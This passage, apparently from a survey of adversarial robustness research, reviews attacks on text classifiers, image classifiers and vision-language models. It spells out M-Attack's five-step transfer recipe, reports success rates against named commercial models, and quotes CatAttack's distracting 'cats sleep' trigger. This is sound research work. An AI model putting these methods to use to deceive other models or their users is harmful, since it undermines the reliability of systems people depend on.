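Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the usual limit on changed words is a poor guide to whether a text attack is valid. Reviews with more changed words looked more suspicious, but people were no less likely to give them the original label. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. These reviews had at most 50 words, and changes may be harder to spot in longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers of scientific papers had trouble locating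 synonym substitutions even when they knew the text had been attacked.

Newer attacks still often change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found that only 7% of its attack's texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the judged texts came from attacks on an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes.

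Researchers now also use language models to check whether altered texts keep their meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to their originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. An automatic judge can thus match a person fairly well, but people often disagree about what counts as the same meaning.

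### Fluent text and single characters

Attacks that penalise unlikely text avoid much of the broken grammar, but fluent text can still have a different meaning. In a news story from Guo and colleagues, their attack changed the European Commission to the "eurozone Union" and accession talks with Turkey to talks with Barcelona. GPT-2 then classified the story as business instead of world news. The new story is false, but a reader would probably still classify it as world news, so the attack is arguably valid against a topic classifier, though it would not be valid if the task were to check facts.

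TextGrad has a fluency penalty. Its developers reported that it changed the meaning of the text in 56.5% of cases, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

Character edits are arguably more valid than word substitutions because most only misspell a word. They also change less of the text. On AG News, successful attacks changed an average of 3.7 characters with Charmer, which edits characters, and 53.2 with TextFooler, which replaces words. The average similarity between the original and altered texts was 0.95 for Charmer and 0.84 for TextFooler.

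Charmer does not require its edits to preserve meaning, so it could change "now" to "not". Readers may also notice the misspellings it introduces, but people make typing errors too, so a misspelling alone is weak evidence of an attack.

### What pixel distance misses

Pixel distance is also only an approximation of human perception. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it may change colour values along a sharp edge from 0 to 1, the largest $L_\infty$ distance possible. Conversely, a perturbation that is small by $L_0$ can change the correct answer. Repainting a few pixels of a distant road sign can change a speed limit of 30 to 80, much as one letter changes "now" to "not".

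An $L_\infty$ budget avoids this problem only when it is small. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can set every value to 0.5 and turn any picture into a plain grey square with no correct answer. Researchers use much smaller budgets, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that a pixel limit does not stop people from noticing a change.

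Some perturbations also influence people's judgement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that images that fooled many models also swayed people who saw them only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. They altered one of two copies of a photograph to make neural networks more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat. They then asked people which copy looked more like a cat, even when neither showed one.

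With budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps, people who had to choose between versions of a photograph picked the networks' favoured version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the budget. The preference was slight, and participants did not mistake the photograph for one of a cat.

In another of the team's experiments, people had to say whether images perturbed with a budget of 32 steps showed a cat or a dog. Even with no time limit, their error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbation was turned upside down. The flipped perturbation is the same size but hardly affects networks, so size alone does not explain the difference, although the original perturbation may have hidden important parts of the animal.

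This 4.6-point increase came at a budget larger than most attacks use, yet it is much smaller than the 17 points Dyrmishi and colleagues found for text. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but image attacks seem to preserve the correct answer more reliably than text attacks.

Researchers still dispute whether people and networks share weaknesses in general. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that this agreement dropped to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues say the earlier studies in this debate used synthetic patterns or plainly visible changes, so the criticism may not apply to their own faint perturbations.

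### Attacking the embeddings directly

Text attacks may succeed less often than image attacks because text models are sturdier, or only because tokens are harder to manipulate than pixels. One way to find out is to change the embeddings directly, since they can move by any amount. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) did this with small language models, changing the embeddings of the first few tokens to make the model continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens.

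In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker who controlled one token's embedding could determine about 24 output tokens with a 50% success rate. Fort then attacked the same model by replacing tokens, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. This attack needed about 8 input tokens to determine each output token, so an embedding gave the attacker roughly 200 times as much control as a token did.

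The embedding also offers far more choices. It consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice from 50,304 tokens amounts to only 15.6 bits. The number of input bits that the attacker needs for each output bit is therefore

$$\frac{512\times 16}{24.2\times 15.6}\approx 21.7$$

for embeddings, and about 8.3 for tokens. Bit for bit, replacing tokens was 2.6 times as effective. A more thorough token search might have needed even fewer tokens and widened this gap. The result suggests that text models are not sturdier and that the small number of possible tokens protects them.

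Fort's experiment set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it does not show how easily a small change to an embedding causes an error. The attacks also aimed to force a particular output rather than to change a classification while the correct answer stayed the same. Fort compared the two attacks on only one model, which is tiny by current standards.

An embedding attack also misses a weakness specific to text. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) argues that large vocabularies contain many words too rare in the training data for a model to learn properly. By chance, some of these words occur mostly with one class, and an attacker can use them as substitutes. The substitutions that Hauser and colleagues collected fit this explanation. The words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while their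 substitutes appeared a median of 18 times. This may be why data augmentation, which shows the model more of these rare words, reduced TextFooler's success rate so much.

Tokens do not protect every input to a language model. Fort points out that models that also accept images insert them as vectors among the text embeddings, so an attacker who controls an image can influence those vectors without choosing tokens.

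## Attacks on current language models and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It combines a vision Transformer or similar network with a language model, so many attacks on image classifiers also apply to it. A successful attack causes a wrong caption or answer, which is harder to score than a wrong label.

### Why the image encoder is exposed

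In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small connecting network places these among the embeddings of the text tokens. The language model receives no other information about the picture. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until its vectors resemble those of a cake, even an excellent language model will probably describe a cake.

Because the encoder takes pixels, an attacker can improve a perturbation in small steps. CLIP, the best-known encoder, learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a sentence $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

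$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\tau\cos(f(x),g(t_i)))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\cos(f(x),g(t_j)))}$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack against CLIP on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. With an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell to zero. To locate the weakness, they replaced CLIP's layers one after another with those of FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP. Replacing only the layer that embeds the image patches raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. FARE's embedding layer responds less to fine detail and more to broad shapes. Much of CLIP's weakness therefore seems to arise in its first layers, before it has combined details into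 objects.

Many models also share encoders that anyone can download. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. An attacker who knows that a product uses a public encoder has white-box access to the part that matters most, even if the rest is secret. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's question either. Silva and colleagues found that a single perturbation of a shared encoder can disrupt captioning, image search and classification. Attacking attention harmed captioning more than attacking the final embedding did.

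### Matching the embedding of another image

Commercial developers rarely publish their encoders, so attackers use public ones as surrogates. They choose a target image $x_t$ and look for a perturbation that makes the original image resemble it to several encoders $f_1,\dots,f_m$ at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\left(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(x_t)\right)$$

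This attack uses the representation matching described earlier for medical images, but with more encoders and against a hidden model. It succeeds if the hidden model describes the target image instead of the original.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains transfer with the same linear approximation as FGSM. A perturbation works on the hidden model if it also points along that model's gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients of the similarity are (1, 3) on one surrogate, (1, −3) on another and (1, −2) on the hidden model. A sign step on the first surrogate alone raises both pixels equally, which changes the hidden model's similarity by 1 − 2 = −1 per unit of step size. Averaging the two surrogates' gradients cancels the part where they differ and leaves (1, 0), so a sign step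 on the average raises only the first pixel and increases the hidden model's similarity by 1 per unit of step size.

Early attacks of this kind mostly failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the failed perturbations were spread almost uniformly and contained no clear details of the target. Some produced vague captions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their own attack, M-Attack, works like this:

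1. Cut a random region covering at least half of the altered image and enlarge it to full size.
2. Do the same with the target image.
3. Compute the average similarity of the two regions under three CLIP encoders.
4. Change the pixels by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the budget.
5. Repeat for 300 steps.

Cropping prevents the perturbation from relying on one exact view of the image. When Li and colleagues compared whole images instead of crops, the similarity on the surrogates was highest but the success rate on the hidden models was lowest. High similarity on the surrogates can therefore indicate overfitting.

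Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in this method. Gradients from successive crops were almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped, so successive steps did little to reinforce each other. This happens largely because of the token grid. A small shift in the crop changes which pixels share a token, which changes the attention weights and then the gradient of every pixel.

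Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K = 10$ crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the random parts of two crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With no correlation, ten crops reduce the variance to 10%. With a correlation of 0.2, they reduce it only to 28%, and no number of crops can guarantee less than 20%. M-Attack-V2 also matches two extra images that resemble the target, reuses part of the previous update, and uses four CLIP encoders that cut images into patches of 14, 16 or 32 pixels. With only two crops per step, the attack took about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

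### Results on commercial models

To score an attack, both teams had the hidden model caption the altered image and the target image. A second language model then rated how similar the captions were, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. With a budget of 16 brightness steps, Zhao and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Hidden model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more encoders |
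|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The two extra surrogates were DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B. Neither is a CLIP model, so adding them made the set of surrogates more varied. This variety seems to help most against the GPT-6 models, where the attack had more room to improve.

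These rates come from 100 pairs of images and vary between runs. With the same budget and attack, the rate for GPT-6 Luna was 76% in the main comparison but 58% in a test of different budgets. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 53% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% against GPT-6 Luna. It still succeeded 97% of the time against Grok 4.7 and 88% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the GPT-6 models and the others is therefore much more reliable than the ranking among the GPT-6 models.

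An attack can also count as a success when the model describes the target only partly. People listed the main keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". In the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra's captions contained all of the keywords in only 20% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's did in 48%.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. The original M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 98% against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, but only 40% against GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate against Claude rose instead, from 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The studies used different language models to judge the captions, but a more lenient or stricter judge could not easily explain large changes in opposite directions. Changes to the image encoders might explain them, but the developers have not published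 enough to tell.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 15 models on 1,000 pairs with the same budget. They required a similarity above 0.5, so their rates are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues:

| Hidden model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
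| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.6% | 69.6% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 56.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.9% | 30.2% | 28.0% |

When FRA-Attack, their own method, compares the images' features, it concentrates on those that vary sharply from one image patch to the next, because slowly varying features mostly repeat what the overall embedding already contains. When it updates the pixels, however, it weakens the fine detail in the gradient. It multiplies each frequency by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the broadest pattern to 1 for the finest, so a pattern halfway between keeps about 35% of its strength. This weakening fits the earlier evidence that fine detail in a perturbation is often specific to one surrogate.

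Removing this filter lowered the success rate from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. Momentum, which keeps part of the previous movement, mattered more. In a smaller test on three commercial models, the average success rate was 60.0% with momentum and 38.0% without it.

The attacks also work on images unlike CLIP's training data. When Zhao and colleagues applied M-Attack-V2 to chest X-rays, it succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o, 95% against Gemini 2.5 and 83% against Claude 3.7. These are older models. The test measured whether they described an unrelated target picture, so it does not measure how often an attacker could cause a particular wrong diagnosis.

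### Where transfer fails

Transfer to a hidden model takes a much larger budget than a white-box attack. An $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 was enough to reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero, but M-Attack-V2 often failed at that budget:

| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 94% | 100% |

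Part of the difference is that the attack on CLIP only had to cause some error, while M-Attack-V2 had to produce a particular description.

At 16 steps, the changes are no longer reliably invisible. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 original pictures and asked them to pick out the altered ones. Participants identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected only 2% of the originals. At 8 steps, they identified 27.4% and wrongly suspected 6.9%. The participants were looking for changes, so an ordinary user would probably notice fewer.

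A single surrogate is usually not enough. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three encoders with one ViT-B/16, FRA-Attack's success rate was only 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that must respect price limits, reports a similar pattern on GPT-4o. One surrogate gave success rates of 13% or 16%, two together gave 41%, and adding two more raised this only to 45%.

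The hidden encoder's design also affects how often an attack succeeds. In a preliminary test, the attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Its perturbations apparently relied partly on how CLIP in particular arranges its embeddings.

FRA-Attack had its lowest success rate, 28.0%, on Gemma 3 27B, and even that may overstate the attack's effect. Four older attacks succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3 but at most 2% of the time on every other model. Their average similarity scores were also much higher on Gemma 3. Gemma 3's captions may be general enough to resemble many target images regardless of the attack.

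Studies disagree about how badly the older attacks fail. Yuan and colleagues measured success rates of 0% to 1% on commercial models for AnyAttack, which first trains a network to generate perturbations. Zhao and colleagues measured 19% to 49%. They used a lower threshold for success and tested other models, but they were also careful to score each altered image against its own target. Scoring images against the wrong targets would produce rates near zero, so some reported failures to transfer could be testing errors.

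Ordinary image processing does not reliably stop the newer attacks. After JPEG compression, M-Attack-V2's success rate was 97% on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.5 and 68% on Claude 3.7. Regenerating much of the image with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise, reduced the rates to 6–8%, but the attacks in that test were not designed to withstand regeneration.

### One perturbation for every image

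The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) instead looks for a single perturbation that makes a captioning model describe any picture with a chosen word. It adapts Patch-Fool to BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, using full access to its weights.

The attack runs a set of photographs through BLIP and finds the patch positions that most often receive the most attention. It then fills these positions with the same content in every photograph and adjusts that content to make "a picture of a" followed by the chosen word more likely. As in Patch-Fool, a second term in the objective increases the model's attention to the altered patches. The attack does not tightly limit pixel changes, so the patches are visible.

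Parekh built each perturbation on 20 photographs and tested it on 50 new ones from a different collection:

| Altered image patches | Average success rate for 11 ordinary words |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 7 | 94% |

Attacks using seven patches, about 1.2% of the picture, succeeded 96% of the time for offensive words and 95% for slang. The paper counts 577 patches in total, but a picture of 384 by 384 pixels has only 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the extra one is presumably the classification token.

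The attack needed to change far fewer pixels when the changes were concentrated than when they were spread out. A version of the attack that could choose pixels anywhere had to change about 20% to 35% of them for comparable results. "Balloon" appeared in 76% of captions when 20% of pixels were changed, and in 98% when 35% were changed.

Parekh describes the ordinary words as absent from BLIP's training captions, but this is doubtful because "cake" and "bottle" are both object categories in that dataset. The attack also worked for rarer words such as "embonpoint" (94%). A bigger limitation is that Parekh tested only BLIP, so it is unknown whether the same patches would fool a current commercial model.

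### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Someone attacking a language model usually controls only the input text. The character changes and word substitutions described in earlier sections still cause errors in language models used as classifiers, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. If a model solves problems step by step, an attacker can add irrelevant text and leave the problem itself unchanged.

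*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) presents CatAttack, an automated search for such additions. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o proposes a distracting sentence, and DeepSeek V3, a cheaper surrogate model, tries to solve the problem with the sentence added. A third model checks the answer. The team then tries the most effective sentences on stronger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1.

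According to *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The sentence is a universal trigger, like the strings Wallace and colleagues found, but it is ordinary English. It also clearly leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas with word substitutions there is usually some doubt.

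The size of the overall effect is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the likelihood of a wrong answer increased by more than 300% for DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs. Taken literally, that means more than four times as many errors. But the wording later in the paper is "more than 300% likely", and The Decoder reports that error rates tripled, so the figure probably means a threefold rise.

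A model whose error rate triples from 2% to 6% still solves 94% of the problems. Repeated attempts can also produce such a rise without any attack, because a reasoning model may answer the same problem differently each time. A model that errs 2% of the time has about a 6% chance of making at least one error in three independent attempts. A fair test therefore gives the unaltered problem as many attempts as the altered one.

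DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have since replaced it. The experiment shows that a trigger can transfer from an ordinary language model to a reasoning model, but it is weak evidence of the error rates of the best models in late 2026.

### Model size and attack compute

Increasing a model's size has not, on its own, reliably protected it from attacks. In the tests by Howe and colleagues described earlier, greater size helped on film reviews but not reliably on spam detection, and attacks became steadily more successful as they used more computation. Comparing model sizes at a single attack strength can therefore mislead, because a larger model may only need a longer attack. Attacking a larger model for the same number of steps also takes more computation, because each forward and backward pass requires more.

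The results of Yuan and colleagues allow a similar comparison for images, between the versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The success rate fell from 80.6% on the smaller model to 77.6% on the larger for FRA-Attack, from 59.6% to 52.6% for M-Attack, and from 77.0% to 69.6% for M-Attack-V2. Four times as many parameters therefore lowered the success rate by only three to seven points. Most of the extra parameters are probably in the language model, which receives the image only after the encoder has processed it.

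More computation also helps the attacker here, to a limited extent. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 62% with five crops per step to 70% with forty, which takes about eight times the computation. Success rates differed between runs by about as much as this gain.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and could in principle notice that something is wrong with an input. For altered images, this has made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues ran FRA-Attack on three models with their reasoning modes off and on:

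| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

Longer reasoning did not help GPT-5 resist the attacks either. Zhao and colleagues measured success rates for M-Attack-V2 of 100%, 96% and 99% at GPT-5's low, medium and high reasoning settings. The rates for M-Attack were 98%, 96% and 93%, which might reflect slightly better resistance, but a five-point drop on 100 pairs could easily be chance.

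The likely reason is that the model reasons from the encoder's vectors, so if these already describe the target image, it has little correct information to use in further text steps. OpenAI's o3 can also reason about the picture itself, yet M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it 98% of the time. In some cases, o3's output mentioned suspicious patterns in the image but still gave the target's description as the answer.

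Longer reasoning has helped more when the attack is in the text. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested reasoning models on addition, multiplication and harder mathematics problems. Each prompt also contained a marked passage where the attacker could write anything, and the model was instructed to ignore it. One of the attacker's goals was to make the model answer 42 regardless of the problem. Most attacks succeeded less often as the models used more computation for reasoning.

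This result is compatible with CatAttack because the two studies used different conditions and measured different things. OpenAI's models were explicitly told to ignore the added passage, whereas the sentence about cats looks like part of the problem. OpenAI measured how the success rate changed with the amount of reasoning, while CatAttack compared error rates with and without a trigger. CatAttack therefore shows that reasoning models can still be distracted, but not whether more reasoning would have reduced their errors.

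## Why high benchmark accuracy does not imply resistance

A benchmark measures an average, while an attacker needs only one bad case near a given input. For inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, drawn at random from some distribution,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[h(x)=y]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr[h(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta \text{ within the budget}]$$

Every perturbation budget lets the attacker leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. But clean accuracy sets no lower limit on robust accuracy, so a model that classifies 99% of test images correctly may have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 99%.

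A larger test set doesn't close the gap between accuracy and resistance. Suppose a model misclassifies only one in a million of the photographs people take. It will then usually make no errors on a test set of 50,000 photographs. But every photograph in the set may still be a tiny perturbation away from an image the model misclassifies, and an attacker computes that perturbation rather than relying on it to occur by chance.

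Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained two convolutional networks on handwritten digits without any defence. The networks had clean accuracies of 99.2% and 99.5%, but under PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 their accuracies dropped to 59.8% and 86.0%. The gap between them grew from 0.3 points to about 26. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network with 93.8% clean accuracy fell to zero under attack.

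### A worked example with Gaussian features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, for example 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

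Let $d$ be 150,528, the number of colour values in a standard picture, and let $\eta$ be $3/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.0077. A single weak feature is then nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 50.3% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that answers with the sign of this average has an accuracy of

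$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$, about 0.0155, against the label, each feature's mean moves from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The shift is about 1.5% of each feature's standard deviation, which is too small to detect by looking at one feature.

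The required shift shrinks as the number of features grows. With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would be 0.108, seven times as large.

A classifier could ignore the weak features and use only $x_1$. Its accuracy would be 95%, and it would keep all of that against any shift smaller than 1, because such a shift cannot change the sign of $x_1$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better on both counts. Against a shift of $2\eta$ or more,

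$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\text{clean accuracy})$$

With $p$ at 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 99.87% can have at most 2.6%. To score above 95%, a classifier has to get some inputs right on which $x_1$ is misleading, so it must follow the weak features when they disagree with $x_1$. An attacker who reverses the weak features on an input where $x_1$ is correct creates the same disagreement, and the classifier again follows the weak features. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

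The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a photograph has far fewer independent features than colour values. The proposed causes of adversarial examples therefore need evidence from real networks.

### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up, as in the Gaussian example. The success of their one-step attack supports this, since a single gradient would be of little use if the loss curved sharply.

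The explanation is incomplete, however. If vision Transformers were nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget, a one-step attack would do about as much damage as a multi-step attack, but Mahmood and colleagues found that it does much less.

Images with many pixels give an attacker many small changes to add up, but their combined effect depends heavily on how the network was trained. Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply a network's outputs can change near a test image, as the largest change in outputs divided by the largest change in any pixel. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, the average was about 32,200 after ordinary training and 288 after adversarial training. The images were the same size in both cases, so the number of pixels does not explain the difference.

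### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0$$

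It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Each weak feature in the Gaussian example is useful because it has a correlation of $\eta$ with the label, but an attack with a budget of $2\eta$ changes that correlation to $-\eta$. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

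To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues created training sets that look wrongly labelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

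In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule to assign each original class its own new class, so each kind of visible object always appeared with the same wrong label.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
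| Perturbed, new class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule is stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible objects would have been wrong almost every time. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images, and using these patterns makes a network both more accurate and more vulnerable.

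Fragile features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should find similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

Text also has fragile features, such as the word "nobody" in Wallace and colleagues' tests on SNLI. Mondal and Jagtap describe an early reading comprehension experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question. The average score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%, and to 7% when the added words didn't have to be grammatical. Matching words between the question and the passage often leads to the right answer on the benchmark, so a model can score well without learning to recognize when a match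 is irrelevant.

Some adversarial examples do not rely on fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes examples that exploit patterns in the data from "bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If altering the image hardly changes the copies' combined output, the perturbation is probably a bug. On convolutional networks, a sizeable share of successful small perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data.

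The two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently when someone flips, crops, rotates or recolours the image slightly. With an $\varepsilon$ of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Examples that Crawford and colleagues had built not to transfer kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to classifying them correctly.

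Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation protects mainly against bugs. This may be why a ViT-B/16 trained that way did so well in Shao and colleagues' test at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a budget at which bugs should be common, but this is a guess because Crawford and colleagues tested no Transformers.

Their results also weaken the evidence from another experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from a training set. Ordinary training on the cleaned images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. They found that the cleaned images still contained fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that these features are hard to remove because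 many of them are small parts of larger, robust patterns.

The relabelling experiment remains the best evidence for any of the proposed causes, because it measures the effect of changing the training data. It shows that a model can learn to be accurate from fragile features alone. The work on bugs shows that removing those features might not be enough to make the model robust.

### Geometry and the distance between classes

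Other theories attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in each dimension, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. A theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of all inputs lie within an $L_2$ distance of 2.33 from an error, whatever the shape of the error region. In 150,528 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 388, so a distance of 2.33 is only 0.6% of that length. On such data, any classifier that makes some errors has an error near most inputs.

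This argument depends on how the data are distributed, and photographs are not Gaussian. A limit that applies to every classifier also can't explain why two digit classifiers with nearly the same accuracy differ so much under attack.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in standard image collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between any two training images with different labels, leaving aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures:

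| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

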